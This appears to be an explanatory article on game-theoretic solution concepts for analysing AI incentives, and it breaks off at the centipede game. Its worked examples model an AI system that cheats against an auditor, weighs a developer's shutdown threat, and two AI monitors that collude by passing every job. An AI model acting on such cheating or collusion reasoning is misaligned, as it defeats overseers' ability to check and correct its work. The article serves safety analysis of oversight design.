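# Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts for Analyzing the Incentives of AI Systems

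## Games, strategies and information sets

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several decision makers act and the result for each depends on what the others do. Researchers in AI safety use it to work out what an AI system has an incentive to do when other agents are present, such as whether a system under inspection gains by cheating or by reporting honestly. A game consists of the players, the options open to each, what each player knows when choosing, and how much each player values every possible outcome. Predicting how the game will be played also requires a *solution concept*, a rule that selects some combinations of behavior as reasonable play. Game theorists have proposed many such rules, and two of them can give opposite answers for the same game.

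A lone decision maker in a fixed environment does not need a solution concept, because some action has the highest expected value. When there is a second agent, the best action can depend on what that agent does. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) describes a woman, Alice, who wants an ocean view and considers poisoning the tree in her neighbor Bob's yard that blocks it. Bob cannot tell whether Alice has poisoned the tree, but he can see whether it is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor. Whether Alice has an incentive to poison the tree depends on how likely Bob is to call the doctor when it looks sick, so any claim about her incentive requires an assumption about Bob.

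### Payoffs, best responses and dominance

The audit game, an invented example, has the same feature. An AI system carries out a task and either complies with its instructions or cheats. An auditor either inspects the work or does not, and an inspection always exposes cheating. The table gives the system's payoff first and the auditor's second.

| | No inspection | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
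| **Cheat** | 1, −4 | −P, −1 |

Undetected cheating raises the system's payoff by 1 and lowers the auditor's by 4. An inspection lowers the auditor's payoff by 1, whether or not it finds cheating. If the auditor catches the system cheating, the system receives a penalty P, which is 4 at first.

A payoff measures how much a player values an outcome, including anything the player cares about besides money or its own fate. Players in game theory maximize *expected* payoff, the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities, so the relative sizes of the gaps between payoffs matter as well as their order. For example, a player with payoffs 0, 1 and 2 for three outcomes is indifferent between getting the middle one for certain and tossing a fair coin between the other two. Each player's scale is arbitrary, so multiplying all of the auditor's payoffs by ten, or adding a constant to them,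 doesn't change the auditor's behavior. The system's −4 and the auditor's −4 therefore can't be treated as equal amounts of harm, and adding them is meaningless without a further principle for comparing the two. An AI system's payoffs are a hypothesis about what its choices promote. The reward that developers used in training is one candidate, but it may be the wrong one.

A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against given strategies of the other players. Suppose the auditor inspects one job in ten at random. Cheating then gives the system an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5 and complying gives 0, so cheating is the best response. If the auditor instead inspects half of the jobs at random, cheating gives the same system 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1.5, so complying is the best response. If two strategies tie for the highest expected payoff,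 both are best responses, and so is every random mixture of them.

Some incentive claims hold whatever the other players do. One strategy *strictly dominates* another if it gives the player a higher payoff against everything the others could do. It *weakly dominates* the other if it is never worse and is better in at least one case. With P = 4, the audit game has no strict or weak dominance, because the system does better by cheating when the auditor stays away and by complying when the auditor inspects. With P = 0, cheating weakly dominates complying, because a cheating system gets 0 if the auditor catches it, the same as a compliant system, and 1 if it escapes. If a system could keep half its gain even after an inspection, for a payoff of 0.5, cheating would strictly dominate, and one could assert an incentive to cheat without knowing anything about the auditor. Situations seldom have a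 strategy that dominates all the others unless someone designed them to.

A player who maximizes expected payoff never plays a strictly dominated strategy, because it is never a best response. A weakly dominated strategy can be a best response to some strategies of the other player. For example, complying is weakly dominated at P = 0, but it ties for best against an auditor who is certain to inspect.

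Dominance by a mixture is also easy to overlook. For example, the original game could have a third option, a small cheat, which earns the system 0.4 without an inspection and −2.5 with one. Complying does worse than the small cheat when there is no inspection, and full cheating does worse when there is one, so neither dominates the small cheat. But tossing a fair coin between complying and full cheating has an expected payoff of 0.5 without an inspection and −2 with one. Both are higher than the small cheat's payoffs, so the coin toss strictly dominates it.

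### Strategies and the game tree

The payoff table, which game theorists call the normal form, has no room for order or for knowledge. The game tree, or extensive form, has both. Each branching point belongs to one player (or to chance), each branch is an action, and the payoffs stand at the ends. With P = 4, the audit game looks like this:

```
System
 |
 |-- comply --> Auditor
 |                |-- no inspection    0,  0
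 |                |-- inspection       0, -1
 |
 |-- cheat ---> Auditor
                  |-- no inspection    1, -4
                  |-- inspection      -4, -1
```

Suppose the system does its work on Monday and the auditor decides on Friday. The system moves first, but whether this order affects the game depends on what the auditor has learned by Friday.

If the auditor has learned nothing about what happened on Monday, the two points marked "Auditor" form one *information set*, a set of decision points that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. The auditor cannot inspect at one point and refrain at the other, and so has only two plans, to inspect or not to inspect. The tree then represents the same game as the table. Redrawing it with the auditor moving first and the system second, equally uninformed, would not change the game. Moves count as simultaneous when neither player observes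 the other's move before choosing, even if one moves first.

Now suppose the auditor can see from a log what the system did. Each of the auditor's decision points becomes a separate information set, and the auditor has four plans: never inspect, always inspect, inspect only after cheating, and inspect only after compliance. The days, actions and final payoffs stay the same, but the added information makes this a different game, whose table has four columns instead of two. Games can also be defined without an explicit order of play, as Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021) do by specifying the information available at each decision.

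The auditor's four plans are strategies. An action is a single move, while a *strategy* is a complete plan that assigns an action to every situation the player could face, including those that never arise. A policy in reinforcement learning likewise covers every possible observation. The distinction matters because different strategies can produce the same observed actions. If a system always complies, an auditor who never inspects and one who inspects only after the system cheats will both have a record with no inspections. Yet the system would gain 1 by cheating against the first auditor and lose 4 by cheating against the second. Similarly, a thousand transcripts of compliant behavior are evidence about a system's actions in the situations that came up, but its strategy in other situations could be almost anything.

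Even in a small game, a player can have many more strategies than actions. Farina (2024), in *Foundations of extensive-form games*, works through Kuhn poker, in which two players each get one private card from a three-card deck of Jack, Queen and King and have one dollar to bet. Player 1 begins by checking or betting. If Player 1 checks and Player 2 bets, Player 1 has to fold or call. A player who holds the Queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the Jack or the King, so those two deals fall into one information set. Player 1 has six information sets, three at the opening and three after a check and a bet, with two actions at each. That makes 2⁶ = 64 deterministic strategies. Some of these differ only in decisions that the strategy never reaches. For example, a player who always bets with the Jack never has to decide whether to call with it, but a full strategy covers that decision too.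 In one of Farina's variations, the dealer tells Player 1 the opponent's card. This splits each information set in two, so Player 1 has twelve information sets and 4,096 strategies, but still only two actions at each set.

### Randomizing and remembering

A *pure* strategy involves no chance. A *mixed* strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the player draws one complete plan before the game starts and then follows it. In a *behavioral* strategy, the player instead draws an action at each information set, independently of earlier draws. A language model that samples each response separately is closer to playing a behavioral strategy than a mixed one.

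The distinction between mixed and behavioral strategies does not matter in most games because they have *perfect recall*, meaning that no player forgets its own past actions or anything it once knew. Formally, all the points in a player's information set must be reached through the same sequence of that player's own earlier information sets and actions. Otherwise, the player could tell the points apart by remembering that sequence. (Perfect *information* is a stronger condition, under which every information set is a single point and players see everything that has happened.) Harold Kuhn proved the central result in 1953. In Foo and Schipper's (2025) version, a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has a corresponding behavioral strategy that reaches each point of the tree with the same probability.

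AI systems can fail this condition in ordinary use. Suppose a user calls a model in two separate sessions with no shared memory, and the model answers A or B each time. A mixed strategy can choose "A both times" or "B both times" with equal probability, so the answers are random but always match. No behavioral strategy can do this, because it draws each answer independently. With fair draws the answers match only half the time, and they are certain to match only if the model gives the same fixed answer in both sessions. Behavioral strategies can also outperform mixed ones. Suppose the model cannot tell which session it is in and earns 1 if the two answers differ. Every pure strategy then gives the same answer twice, so every pure or mixed strategy earns 0, while a fresh coin toss in each session earns 0.5 on average.

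An analyst can model the sessions of such a system as a single forgetful player or as separate players with the same payoffs. In the single-player model, the familiar results may fail, and Foo and Schipper note that an equilibrium may not even be feasible.

### Influence diagrams

Game trees grow fast, and it can be hard to see from them who knows what. Koller and Milch introduced the *multi-agent influence diagram*, a graph with ovals for chance events, rectangles for decisions and diamonds for payoffs. An arrow into a decision means that the player knows the value at its tail when deciding, so a missing arrow shows what a tree would show with an information set. The audit game needs two decisions and two payoffs, with arrows from both decisions to both payoffs. With no arrow between the decisions, the moves are simultaneous; an arrow from the system's decision to the auditor's gives the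 version with the log. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) gives both a tree and a diagram for a game in which a hiring algorithm sees whether an applicant went to university but not whether the applicant is hard-working, which is private information that game theorists call a type. The tree has four decision points for the algorithm, grouped into two information sets. The diagram has one decision, with no arrow to it from the applicant's type. Diagrams can be much smaller than trees. For a row of landowners who build along a road, each seeing only the plots just before their own, Koller and Milch find that the diagram grows in proportion to the number of owners and the tree exponentially. Trees remain better suited to games in which an early move decides which later choices exist.

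### Does a larger penalty reduce cheating?

Raising P in the audit game can deter cheating if the auditor keeps inspecting one job in ten. At P = 4, cheating is worth 0.5 to the system. At P = 19, it is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 19 = −1, so complying becomes the best response.

But the auditor chooses the inspection rate. The penalty is not in the auditor's payoffs, but it may still affect what the auditor does. Each inspection costs the auditor 1 and is useful only for avoiding the loss of 4 from undetected cheating. If the auditor expects the penalty to deter cheating, it has less reason to inspect, and if the system expects fewer inspections, the penalty deters it less. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, treat such questions as causal and point out that with several agents one must trace the dependencies between the agents' strategies as well as those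 in the environment. The payoff table does not specify how far each player adjusts to the other, or whether the auditor can commit to an inspection rate in advance. A solution concept has to supply these assumptions, so the effect of a larger P on cheating depends on which one the analyst picks.

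## Nash equilibrium

The most widely used solution concept is *Nash equilibrium*, a strategy profile (one strategy for each player) in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Write sᵢ for player i's strategy, s₋ᵢ for the strategies of all the other players, and uᵢ for player i's expected payoff. The profile s is a Nash equilibrium if

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

for every player i and every strategy tᵢ, pure or mixed, that player i could use instead. Each comparison changes one player's strategy and holds the others fixed.

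The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of the pure strategies in it, so an analyst only has to check deviations to pure strategies. Nash (1951) pointed out in *Non-Cooperative Games* that, for the same reason, players in equilibrium use only pure strategies that are optimal against the other players' strategies. A player who mixes must therefore get the same expected payoff from every pure strategy in the mixture, since otherwise the player would gain by dropping the worse ones.

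### Solving the audit game

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium of the audit game, so in any equilibrium at least one player must randomize. If the system complies and the auditor does not inspect, the system gains by cheating. If the system cheats, the auditor gains by inspecting. Once the auditor inspects, the system gains by complying, and the auditor then gains by saving the cost of the inspection.

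Let q be the probability that the system cheats and r the probability that the auditor inspects. Inspecting gives the auditor −1 whatever the system does. Not inspecting gives an expected payoff of −4q, because the auditor loses 4 if the system cheats. The auditor is indifferent when −4q = −1, so q = 1/4. The system gets 0 from complying and (1 − r) − rP = 1 − r(1 + P) from cheating. These are equal when r = 1/(1 + P), which is 1/5 for P = 4.

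As long as P is positive, this is the only equilibrium. If the system cheated more than a quarter of the time, the auditor would always inspect, and the system would do better to comply. If it cheated less than a quarter of the time, the auditor would never inspect, and the system would do better to cheat every time. So q must be 1/4. The system will mix only if it is indifferent between cheating and complying, so r must be 1/(1 + P).

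| | P = 4 | P = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| **Jobs on which the system cheats** | 25% | 25% |
| **Jobs that the auditor inspects** | 20% | 10% |
| **Jobs with undetected cheating** | 20% | 22.5% |
| **System's expected payoff** | 0 | 0 |
| **Auditor's expected payoff** | −1 | −1 |

### Why a larger penalty does not reduce cheating

Raising the penalty from 4 to 9 halves the inspection rate and leaves the cheating rate at 1/4, so undetected cheating becomes slightly more common. This happens because each player's probabilities have to make the *other* player indifferent, so they depend only on the other player's payoffs. The penalty appears only in the system's payoffs, so it affects only how often the auditor inspects.

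Reducing cheating in this equilibrium requires changing the auditor's payoffs. If an inspection costs c and undetected cheating costs the auditor L, the same calculation gives q = c/L. Halving the inspection cost to 0.5 cuts the probability of cheating from 1/4 to 1/8. *Mixed and Continuous Strategies* (Rasmusen, 2005) obtains the same formulas for a tax agency and a group of suspects, in a game that differs from the audit game only by constants added to the payoffs. Both are inspection games, a family that *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces back to work on arms control in the 1960s.

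The political scientist George Tsebelis made the result well known. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) concluded that under a wide variety of conditions harsher penalties leave crime unchanged at equilibrium and reduce law enforcement. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) reached the same conclusion in two further models, one with more strategies and one in which both sides have private information, but also discussed models that lead to different conclusions.

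The result assumes that the auditor has cut back on inspections, because it compares one equilibrium with another. At a fixed inspection rate, a large enough penalty would still stop the cheating. The result also assumes that being caught is already worse for the system than complying. If a system that is caught keeps half its gain (P = −0.5), it always cheats. In that case the formula gives an inspection probability of 2, and Rasmusen notes that an impossible probability indicates that the game has no mixed equilibrium. Introducing a penalty of 4 would reduce cheating from 100% to 25%, but further increases would have no effect on the cheating rate.

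Tsebelis's conclusion also requires that the penalty not change the auditor's payoffs. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) rejects the conclusion for tax evasion partly because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. In the audit game, if the system pays the penalty to the auditor as a fine, the auditor is indifferent when −1 + qP = −4q, so q = 1/(4 + P), and raising P from 4 to 9 cuts cheating from 1/8 to 1/13. A penalty that hurts the auditor can also increase cheating. Shutting down a useful AI system hurts its developer, and if this lowers the auditor's payoff from each catch by 2, cheating rises to 1/2.

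### Existence

*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proves in two short paragraphs that every finite game (finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies) has at least one equilibrium in pure or mixed strategies. One profile "counters" another if each strategy in it is a best response to the other profile, so an equilibrium is a profile that counters itself. The set of profiles that counter a given profile is never empty, and it is convex because a mixture of best responses is also a best response. Because payoffs change continuously with the probabilities, if a sequence of profiles and a sequence of profiles that counter them both converge, the limit of the second counters the limit of the first. Under these conditions, a theorem by Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that some profile counters itself.

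The 1951 proof uses Brouwer's older fixed-point theorem and shows more of the mechanics. For each pure strategy a of player i, let gᵢ(a) be the amount that the player would gain by switching to a, or 0 if switching would not help. Then adjust the probability of a as follows, where the sum runs over all of the player's pure strategies:

new probability of a = (old probability of a + gᵢ(a)) / (1 + Σ gᵢ)

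The rule shifts probability toward strategies that would have done better. In the audit game with P = 4, suppose each player starts by choosing each of its two strategies with probability 1/2. The system's average payoff is −0.75, and it would gain 0.75 by complying, so the rule lowers its probability of cheating from 1/2 to 0.5/1.75 = 2/7. The auditor would gain 0.5 by inspecting, so the rule raises its probability of inspecting from 1/2 to 2/3.

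If the profile is an equilibrium, all the gains are 0 and the rule changes nothing. Conversely, suppose the rule leaves a profile unchanged. Among the pure strategies that a player uses, at least one does no better than the player's average, so its gain is 0. Its probability can stay the same only if the denominator is 1, which means that all of the player's gains are 0, so the profile is an equilibrium. In the audit game, the possible profiles form a square, with q along one side and r along the other, and in larger games they form a similar solid shape in more dimensions. By Brouwer's theorem, any continuous map from such a shape to itself leaves some point unchanged, so an equilibrium exists. Applying the rule repeatedly does not always lead to one, so finding an equilibrium is a separate problem.

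A Nash equilibrium may not exist in a game with infinitely many strategies. For example, a player who wants to pick the largest real number below 1,000 has no best response, because a larger one is always available. Nash's existence theorem also relies on mixed strategies, which randomize over complete plans, so it doesn't guarantee an equilibrium for a forgetful system that can only draw each action independently.

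### What equilibrium does not guarantee

An equilibrium can be bad for every player. The standard example is the *prisoner's dilemma*. The version here uses payoffs from *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004), and its players are two rival states developing autonomous weapons.

| | Limit | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Accelerate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Accelerating strictly dominates limiting, since a state that accelerates gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival limits, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival accelerates. The only equilibrium is for both states to accelerate, although both would prefer that both limit. There is therefore no reason to expect players to avoid an outcome just because it is worse for all of them.

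The weapons story comes from *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which turned entries in a catalog of AI risks into scenarios structured as simple games and asked 15 language models to choose an action. In 490 prisoner's dilemmas, the models picked the cooperative action 47% of the time on average, ranging from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus. A model that cooperates may be failing to maximize the payoffs in the story, or it may have different payoffs. For instance, if it cares about the sum of the two states' payoffs, limiting gives a total of 4 rather than 3 when the rival limits, and 3 rather than 2 when the rival accelerates. Limiting is then the dominant strategy, so the model is not in a prisoner's dilemma.

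A game can also have several equilibria. Suppose two AI agents from different companies have to use the same communication protocol to work together. Each gets 2 if both use its own company's protocol, 1 if both use the other's, and 0 if they use different protocols. This game is known as the battle of the sexes. Both using the first protocol is an equilibrium, and so is both using the second. In a third equilibrium, each agent picks its own company's protocol with probability 2/3. They then match only 4/9 of the time and get 2/3 each on average, which is less than the 1 that either would get if both always used the other's protocol. When a game has several equilibria, an analyst has to specify which ones a claim about incentives covers. Hammond and colleagues, for example, ask whether a change would raise an agent's expected payoff in *every* Nash equilibrium.

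A Nash equilibrium rules out profitable deviations by one player at a time, but not by several players together. Nash assumed that each participant acts without collaborating or communicating with the others. This assumption matters for schemes in which AI systems check one another. Rasmusen describes a scheme that rewards two auditors if their reports agree. Suppose two AI monitors each gain 1 if their verdicts on a job match and lose 0.2 if they examine it, and half of all jobs are faulty. If both examine every job and report truthfully, each gets 0.8. If one switches to passing everything, their verdicts match only half the time and it gets 0.5, so honest monitoring is an equilibrium. But if both pass everything, each gets 1, so they would gain by colluding. Collusion is also an equilibrium, because neither would gain by returning to honest monitoring alone.

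The definition also does not imply that players will ever reach an equilibrium. In the audit game, players who take turns switching to a pure best response cycle through the four outcomes forever. Predicting that players will reach an equilibrium requires further assumptions about what they know or how they learn.

### How to interpret a mixed strategy

In the equilibrium of the audit game, the system cheats with probability 1/4, but it has no reason to prefer that probability, because every other one gives it the same payoff. If it cheated 26% of the time instead, the auditor's best response would be to inspect every job, and the two players' strategies would no longer be an equilibrium. The equilibrium probabilities are the ones at which no player has a reason to change. Osborne stresses that, in the theory, players do not choose their probabilities to keep others indifferent.

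Players sometimes do randomize. Tax agencies select some returns for audit at random, and an AI developer could use a random number generator to decide which transcripts to review. Randomizing helps an auditor because a system that could predict the inspections would cheat on the uninspected jobs.

Alternatively, the probabilities can describe other people's uncertainty about a player who does not randomize. In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi showed how this could work in an argument known as *purification*. Suppose the auditor's cost of inspecting varies from job to job, evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, and only the auditor knows the current cost. The system's payoff from cheating also varies, by up to 0.1 in either direction, and only the system knows by how much. With P = 4, the auditor inspects whenever the cost is below about 0.94, which happens on about 21.1% of jobs. The system cheats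 whenever its payoff from cheating is high enough, which happens on about 23.6%. Each almost always has a definite best choice but looks random to the other. If the variations are a tenth as large, the auditor inspects 20.1% of jobs and the system cheats on 24.9%. As the variations shrink to zero, these figures approach 1/5 and 1/4. This also answers the worry about indifference, because the players now have a reason to act as they do.

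A mixed strategy can also represent shares of a population. For example, a quarter of the AI systems in use might always cheat while the rest always comply, with each auditor facing one system drawn at random. The expected payoffs are the same as when every system cheats a quarter of the time, but the effect of removing a system that has cheated is different. Removal helps if the cheaters are a fixed minority, but if all systems randomize in the same way, the replacement will be no better. The population interpretation also requires systems that behave differently from one another. It doesn't fit copies of a single model that respond identically to the same job, because either all of them cheat on that job or none do.

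### Approximate equilibrium

Algorithms for large games usually find only approximate equilibria. In an *ε-equilibrium*, no player can raise its expected payoff by more than ε by changing strategy alone. An exact Nash equilibrium is the case ε = 0. Expected payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities in players' strategies, so strategies close enough to an exact equilibrium form an ε-equilibrium with a small ε.

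But a small ε doesn't mean that the players' behavior is close to an exact equilibrium. Take the audit game with P = 99. In the exact equilibrium, the auditor inspects 1% of jobs and the system cheats on 25%. Now suppose the auditor still inspects 1% but the system never cheats. The system cannot gain by changing its strategy, and the auditor can gain only 0.01, by ending inspections. This profile is therefore a 0.01-equilibrium, even though the cheating rate is 0 instead of 25% and the auditor's payoff is −0.01 instead of −1. ε is small because an auditor who inspects so rarely would save little by stopping, however far the system's behavior is from equilibrium.

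So an auditor who tolerates or doesn't notice a tiny loss could deter all cheating with a large penalty, contrary to the exact result. Which prediction is better depends on how closely the auditor maximizes its payoff, which can't be determined from ε alone. The size of ε is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the payoffs, which is arbitrary.

Mistakes in rare situations are another problem. If an AI system makes a mistake that lowers its payoff by 1,000 in a situation that comes up once in a million jobs, correcting the mistake raises its expected payoff by only 0.001 per job, which a test based on average gains could easily fail to detect. If the situation never arises under the players' current strategies, the mistake doesn't affect their expected payoffs, and even an exact Nash equilibrium can include it.

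## Subgame-perfect equilibrium and non-credible threats

A Nash equilibrium can include a harmful plan for a situation that never arises, and that plan may be the reason the other players avoid the situation. For example, suppose a developer has announced that it will shut down its AI system if the system cheats, and the developer can see from a log whether it has. Payoffs are listed with the system's first.

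```
System
 |
 |-- comply                           0,  0
 |
 |-- cheat ---> Developer
                  |-- keep running    1, -4
                  |-- shut down      -4, -6
```

In one Nash equilibrium, the system complies and the developer plans to shut it down if it cheats. The system would lose 4 by cheating, and the developer gets 0 whatever it plans, because the system complies. But if the system did cheat, the developer would get −4 by keeping it running and −6 by shutting it down, so the developer would keep it running. The plan is a *non-credible threat*, a planned reaction that the player would not want to carry out when the time came. In another Nash equilibrium, the system cheats and the developer keeps it running. Whether the system has an incentive to cheat therefore depends on whether the analyst accepts the first equilibrium.

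Credibility in this sense depends on the developer's payoffs, not on how sincerely it announces the threat. If a shutdown gave the developer a payoff of −3 instead of −6, the developer would prefer to carry out the threat, and the system would do better to comply.

The same problem can affect rules that engineers write for machines. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) discusses automated cars that need a protocol for passing through a parking-lot entrance too narrow for two cars. Even a protocol that is a Nash equilibrium may depend on non-credible threats.

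### Subgames and backward induction

In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a solution concept that excludes such threats. It relies on *subgames*, parts of the tree that players could play as games in their own right. *Equilibrium Refinements* (Wolitzky, 2024) defines a subgame as a single decision point and everything that follows it. A subgame may not split an information set, so if it contains one of several points that a player cannot tell apart, it must contain them all. A strategy profile is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* if it gives a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, because the whole game counts as a subgame.

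When players can see all earlier moves, *backward induction* finds these equilibria. The analyst starts with the decisions that no other decision follows and finds the best action for the player who moves there. The analyst then replaces each of these decisions with the resulting payoffs and repeats the process until reaching the first move. In the shutdown game, the developer would keep the system running, so the analyst replaces its decision with the payoffs 1 and −4. The system then compares 1 for cheating with 0 for complying, and cheats. Wolitzky states the general theorem that every finite game of perfect information has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure strategies, which backward induction finds, and that there is only one if no payoffs are tied. If some moves are simultaneous, the analyst can solve the smallest subgames for a Nash equilibrium and work backward in the same way.

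Hammond and colleagues (2021) describe two autonomous taxis that park one after the other, each in front of either an expensive hotel or a cheap one. If the second taxi always parked at the expensive hotel, the first would do better at the cheap one. But once the first taxi is at the expensive hotel, the second gets a payoff of 3 at the cheap hotel and only 2 at the expensive one, so it would not carry out this plan. The game has three pure Nash equilibria, only one of which is subgame perfect.

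Calling a threat non-credible assumes that the analyst has the payoffs right. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) points out that only two of the game's several Nash equilibria are subgame perfect, and that in both the second player accepts any positive amount. The tutorial adds that people often play neither a Nash nor a subgame-perfect equilibrium in practice. Someone who resents a low offer may prefer to reject it, and that person's threat to do so is credible.

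### The warehouse robots

Excluding non-credible threats can still leave several equilibria, as in a game from the 2023 paper by Hammond and colleagues. Robot one fulfills orders in a warehouse and can move quickly or slowly. Robot two sees which it does and decides whether to patrol. If robot one moves quickly, it breaks something with probability 1/3. A patrol repairs any damage but obstructs robot one half of the time. Robot one gets 5 for a quick order or 2 for a slow one, and loses 3 if it breaks something. Robot two gets 6 if everything ends up in good repair, and a patrol costs it 1. These are the expected payoffs, with robot one's first:

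| | No patrol | Patrol |
|---|---|---|
| **Quick** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| **Slow** | 2, 6 | 1, 5 |

When robot two obstructs it, robot one gets 0 and loses nothing to breakages. Moving quickly against a patrol is therefore worth 1/2 × (5 − 1) = 2, where the 1 is the expected loss from breakages. The table lists outcomes and is not the normal form, because robot two sees robot one's move and so has four strategies.

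Suppose robot two plans to patrol whatever robot one does. Robot one then gets 2 by moving quickly and 1 by moving slowly, so it moves quickly. Against a quick robot, robot two gets 5 by patrolling and 4 by not patrolling, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if robot one moved slowly, robot two would get 5 by patrolling and 6 by not patrolling, so its plan to patrol anyway is not credible. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, robot two patrols only after a quick move.

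Robot one then gets 2 whether it moves quickly or slowly, so both choices are subgame perfect. However, moving slowly is optimal only if robot one is certain that robot two will not make a mistake. Suppose robot two fails to patrol after a quick move with a small probability ε, and patrols after a slow move with a small probability δ. Moving quickly is then worth 2(1 − ε) + 4ε = 2 + 2ε, and moving slowly is worth 2(1 − δ) + δ = 2 − δ, so moving quickly is better if there is any chance of either mistake.

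Selten introduced a stricter concept for such cases, now called *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium*. *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) defined it and renamed the older concept "subgame perfect". The definition uses Nash equilibria under the constraint that every player must choose every available action with at least some small positive probability. A strategy profile is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of such equilibria for at least one way of shrinking these minimum probabilities to zero. In the warehouse game's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, robot one moves quickly and robot two patrols only after a quick move.

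This conclusion depends on robot one not being penalized for breakages when it is obstructed. If it were penalized, moving quickly against a patrol would be worth 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. There would be no tie, and robot one would move slowly in both the subgame-perfect and the trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

The stricter concept can also select an outcome that is worse for everyone. In the 2021 paper, Hammond and colleagues describe two governments whose algorithms decide at the same time whether to launch a cyberattack. Mutual restraint and mutual attack are both Nash equilibria. Both sides suffer damage when both attack, but only mutual attack is trembling-hand perfect, because restraint is weakly dominated.

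Trembling-hand perfection doesn't model players with a real error rate, because it takes the limit as mistakes shrink to zero. In the shutdown game, if the developer shuts down a cheating system with probability s, the system's expected payoff from cheating is (1 − s) − 4s = 1 − 5s. This is positive when s is tiny, so the system still cheats in the trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. But a developer that shut down cheating systems by mistake more than 20% of the time would deter cheating.

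Where the mistakes occur also matters. In a payoff table, a mistake is a slip from one complete plan to another, so a player's errors at different points can be correlated. Wolitzky notes that an equilibrium that is perfect in this sense may not be subgame perfect. Selten therefore treated each information set as if a separate agent with the player's payoffs made the decision there, so that mistakes at different information sets are independent.

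### Hidden information

In the original audit game, subgame perfection excludes no Nash equilibria. The auditor's two decision points share an information set, so no subgame can begin at either one, and the only subgame is the whole game. This rule makes sense because the auditor's best decision depends on how likely the system is to have cheated, which the system's strategy determines. A subgame that began after the system cheated would leave out that probability and treat the auditor as if it knew about the cheating.

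But the same rule allows some threats that are not credible. Suppose the log in the shutdown game records that the system cheated but not how. A small cheat has the same payoffs as before. A large cheat gives the system 2 and the developer −5 if the developer leaves the system running, and −4 and −7 respectively if the developer shuts it down. Shutting the system down lowers the developer's payoff by 2 in either case. But the developer cannot tell the two cases apart, so its decision no longer begins a subgame. The equilibrium in which the threat of a shutdown makes the system comply is now subgame perfect, even though the developer is no more willing to carry out the threat than before.

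Trembling-hand perfection excludes this equilibrium. If the system sometimes cheats by mistake, the developer has to act on its plan, and the developer does better by keeping the system running. Sequential equilibrium, which requires each decision to be optimal given the player's beliefs, excludes it too. Such concepts are especially important in games where players have private information from the start. Wolitzky points out that these games have no proper subgames (subgames smaller than the whole game).

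### More subgames in influence diagrams

An influence diagram shows which variables each payoff depends on, so it can reveal subgames that the tree does not have. Hammond and colleagues (2023) consider a variant of the hiring game in which the firm cares only about the applicant's education, not the hidden temperament. The tree has the same shape as before. Each of the algorithm's information sets contains one point for a hard-working applicant and one for a lazy one, so the tree has no proper subgame.

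The diagram has no arrow from the applicant's temperament to the firm's payoff. Once the algorithm knows the applicant's education, neither temperament nor the applicant's strategy affects which hiring decision is best. The algorithm's decision and the firm's payoff therefore form a subgame for each level of education. In the original game, the firm cares about temperament, so the best decision depends on which applicants choose to go to university.

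A subgame of a diagram must include, for each decision in it, every variable whose probabilities or decision rule could affect the best choice. It must also include everything on a path of arrows from one of its variables to another. An analyst can check the first requirement from the arrows alone by attaching an imaginary extra cause to a variable and asking whether, given the decision and what the player knew when making it, the extra cause could still carry information about the payoffs that the decision affects. If so, the variable belongs in the subgame. Unlike a subgame of a tree, a subgame of a diagram does not have to include everything that happens later.

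A poster by Hammond and colleagues gives payoffs for a taxi game with the same structure. A driver offers a customer a ride at full price or at a discount. The customer gets 1 from a full-price ride, 2 from a discounted ride and 0 from refusing. The driver gets 2 from a full-price ride and 1 from a discounted one. If the customer refuses, the driver gets 0, or −1 if the driver has had too few journeys that day, which the customer cannot see. In one Nash equilibrium, the driver always offers the discount because the customer would refuse to pay full price. This threat is not credible, because the customer prefers a full-price ride to no ride. Subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium in the diagram but not in the tree. The tree has no proper subgame, whereas the diagram has one because the number of earlier journeys does not affect the customer's payoff.

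Every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the diagram is also subgame perfect in the tree, but an equilibrium that is subgame perfect in the tree may not be subgame perfect in the diagram. Diagrams still do not exclude every non-credible threat. In the example with small and large cheats, the developer's payoff depends on which kind of cheating occurred. The arrows show this dependence but not that a shutdown is worse for the developer in both cases, so the diagram, like the tree, has no proper subgame.

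A game may have no subgame-perfect equilibrium, even in mixed strategies, if one player does not remember enough. Hammond and colleagues construct a four-player diagram in which this happens.

### The objection from the centipede game

Backward induction assumes that players will act rationally from any point onward, including points that rational players would never reach. *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) questioned this assumption with an example that became known as the centipede game. The version here has six moves and uses payoffs from *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann, 1998). Ann and Bob take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue.

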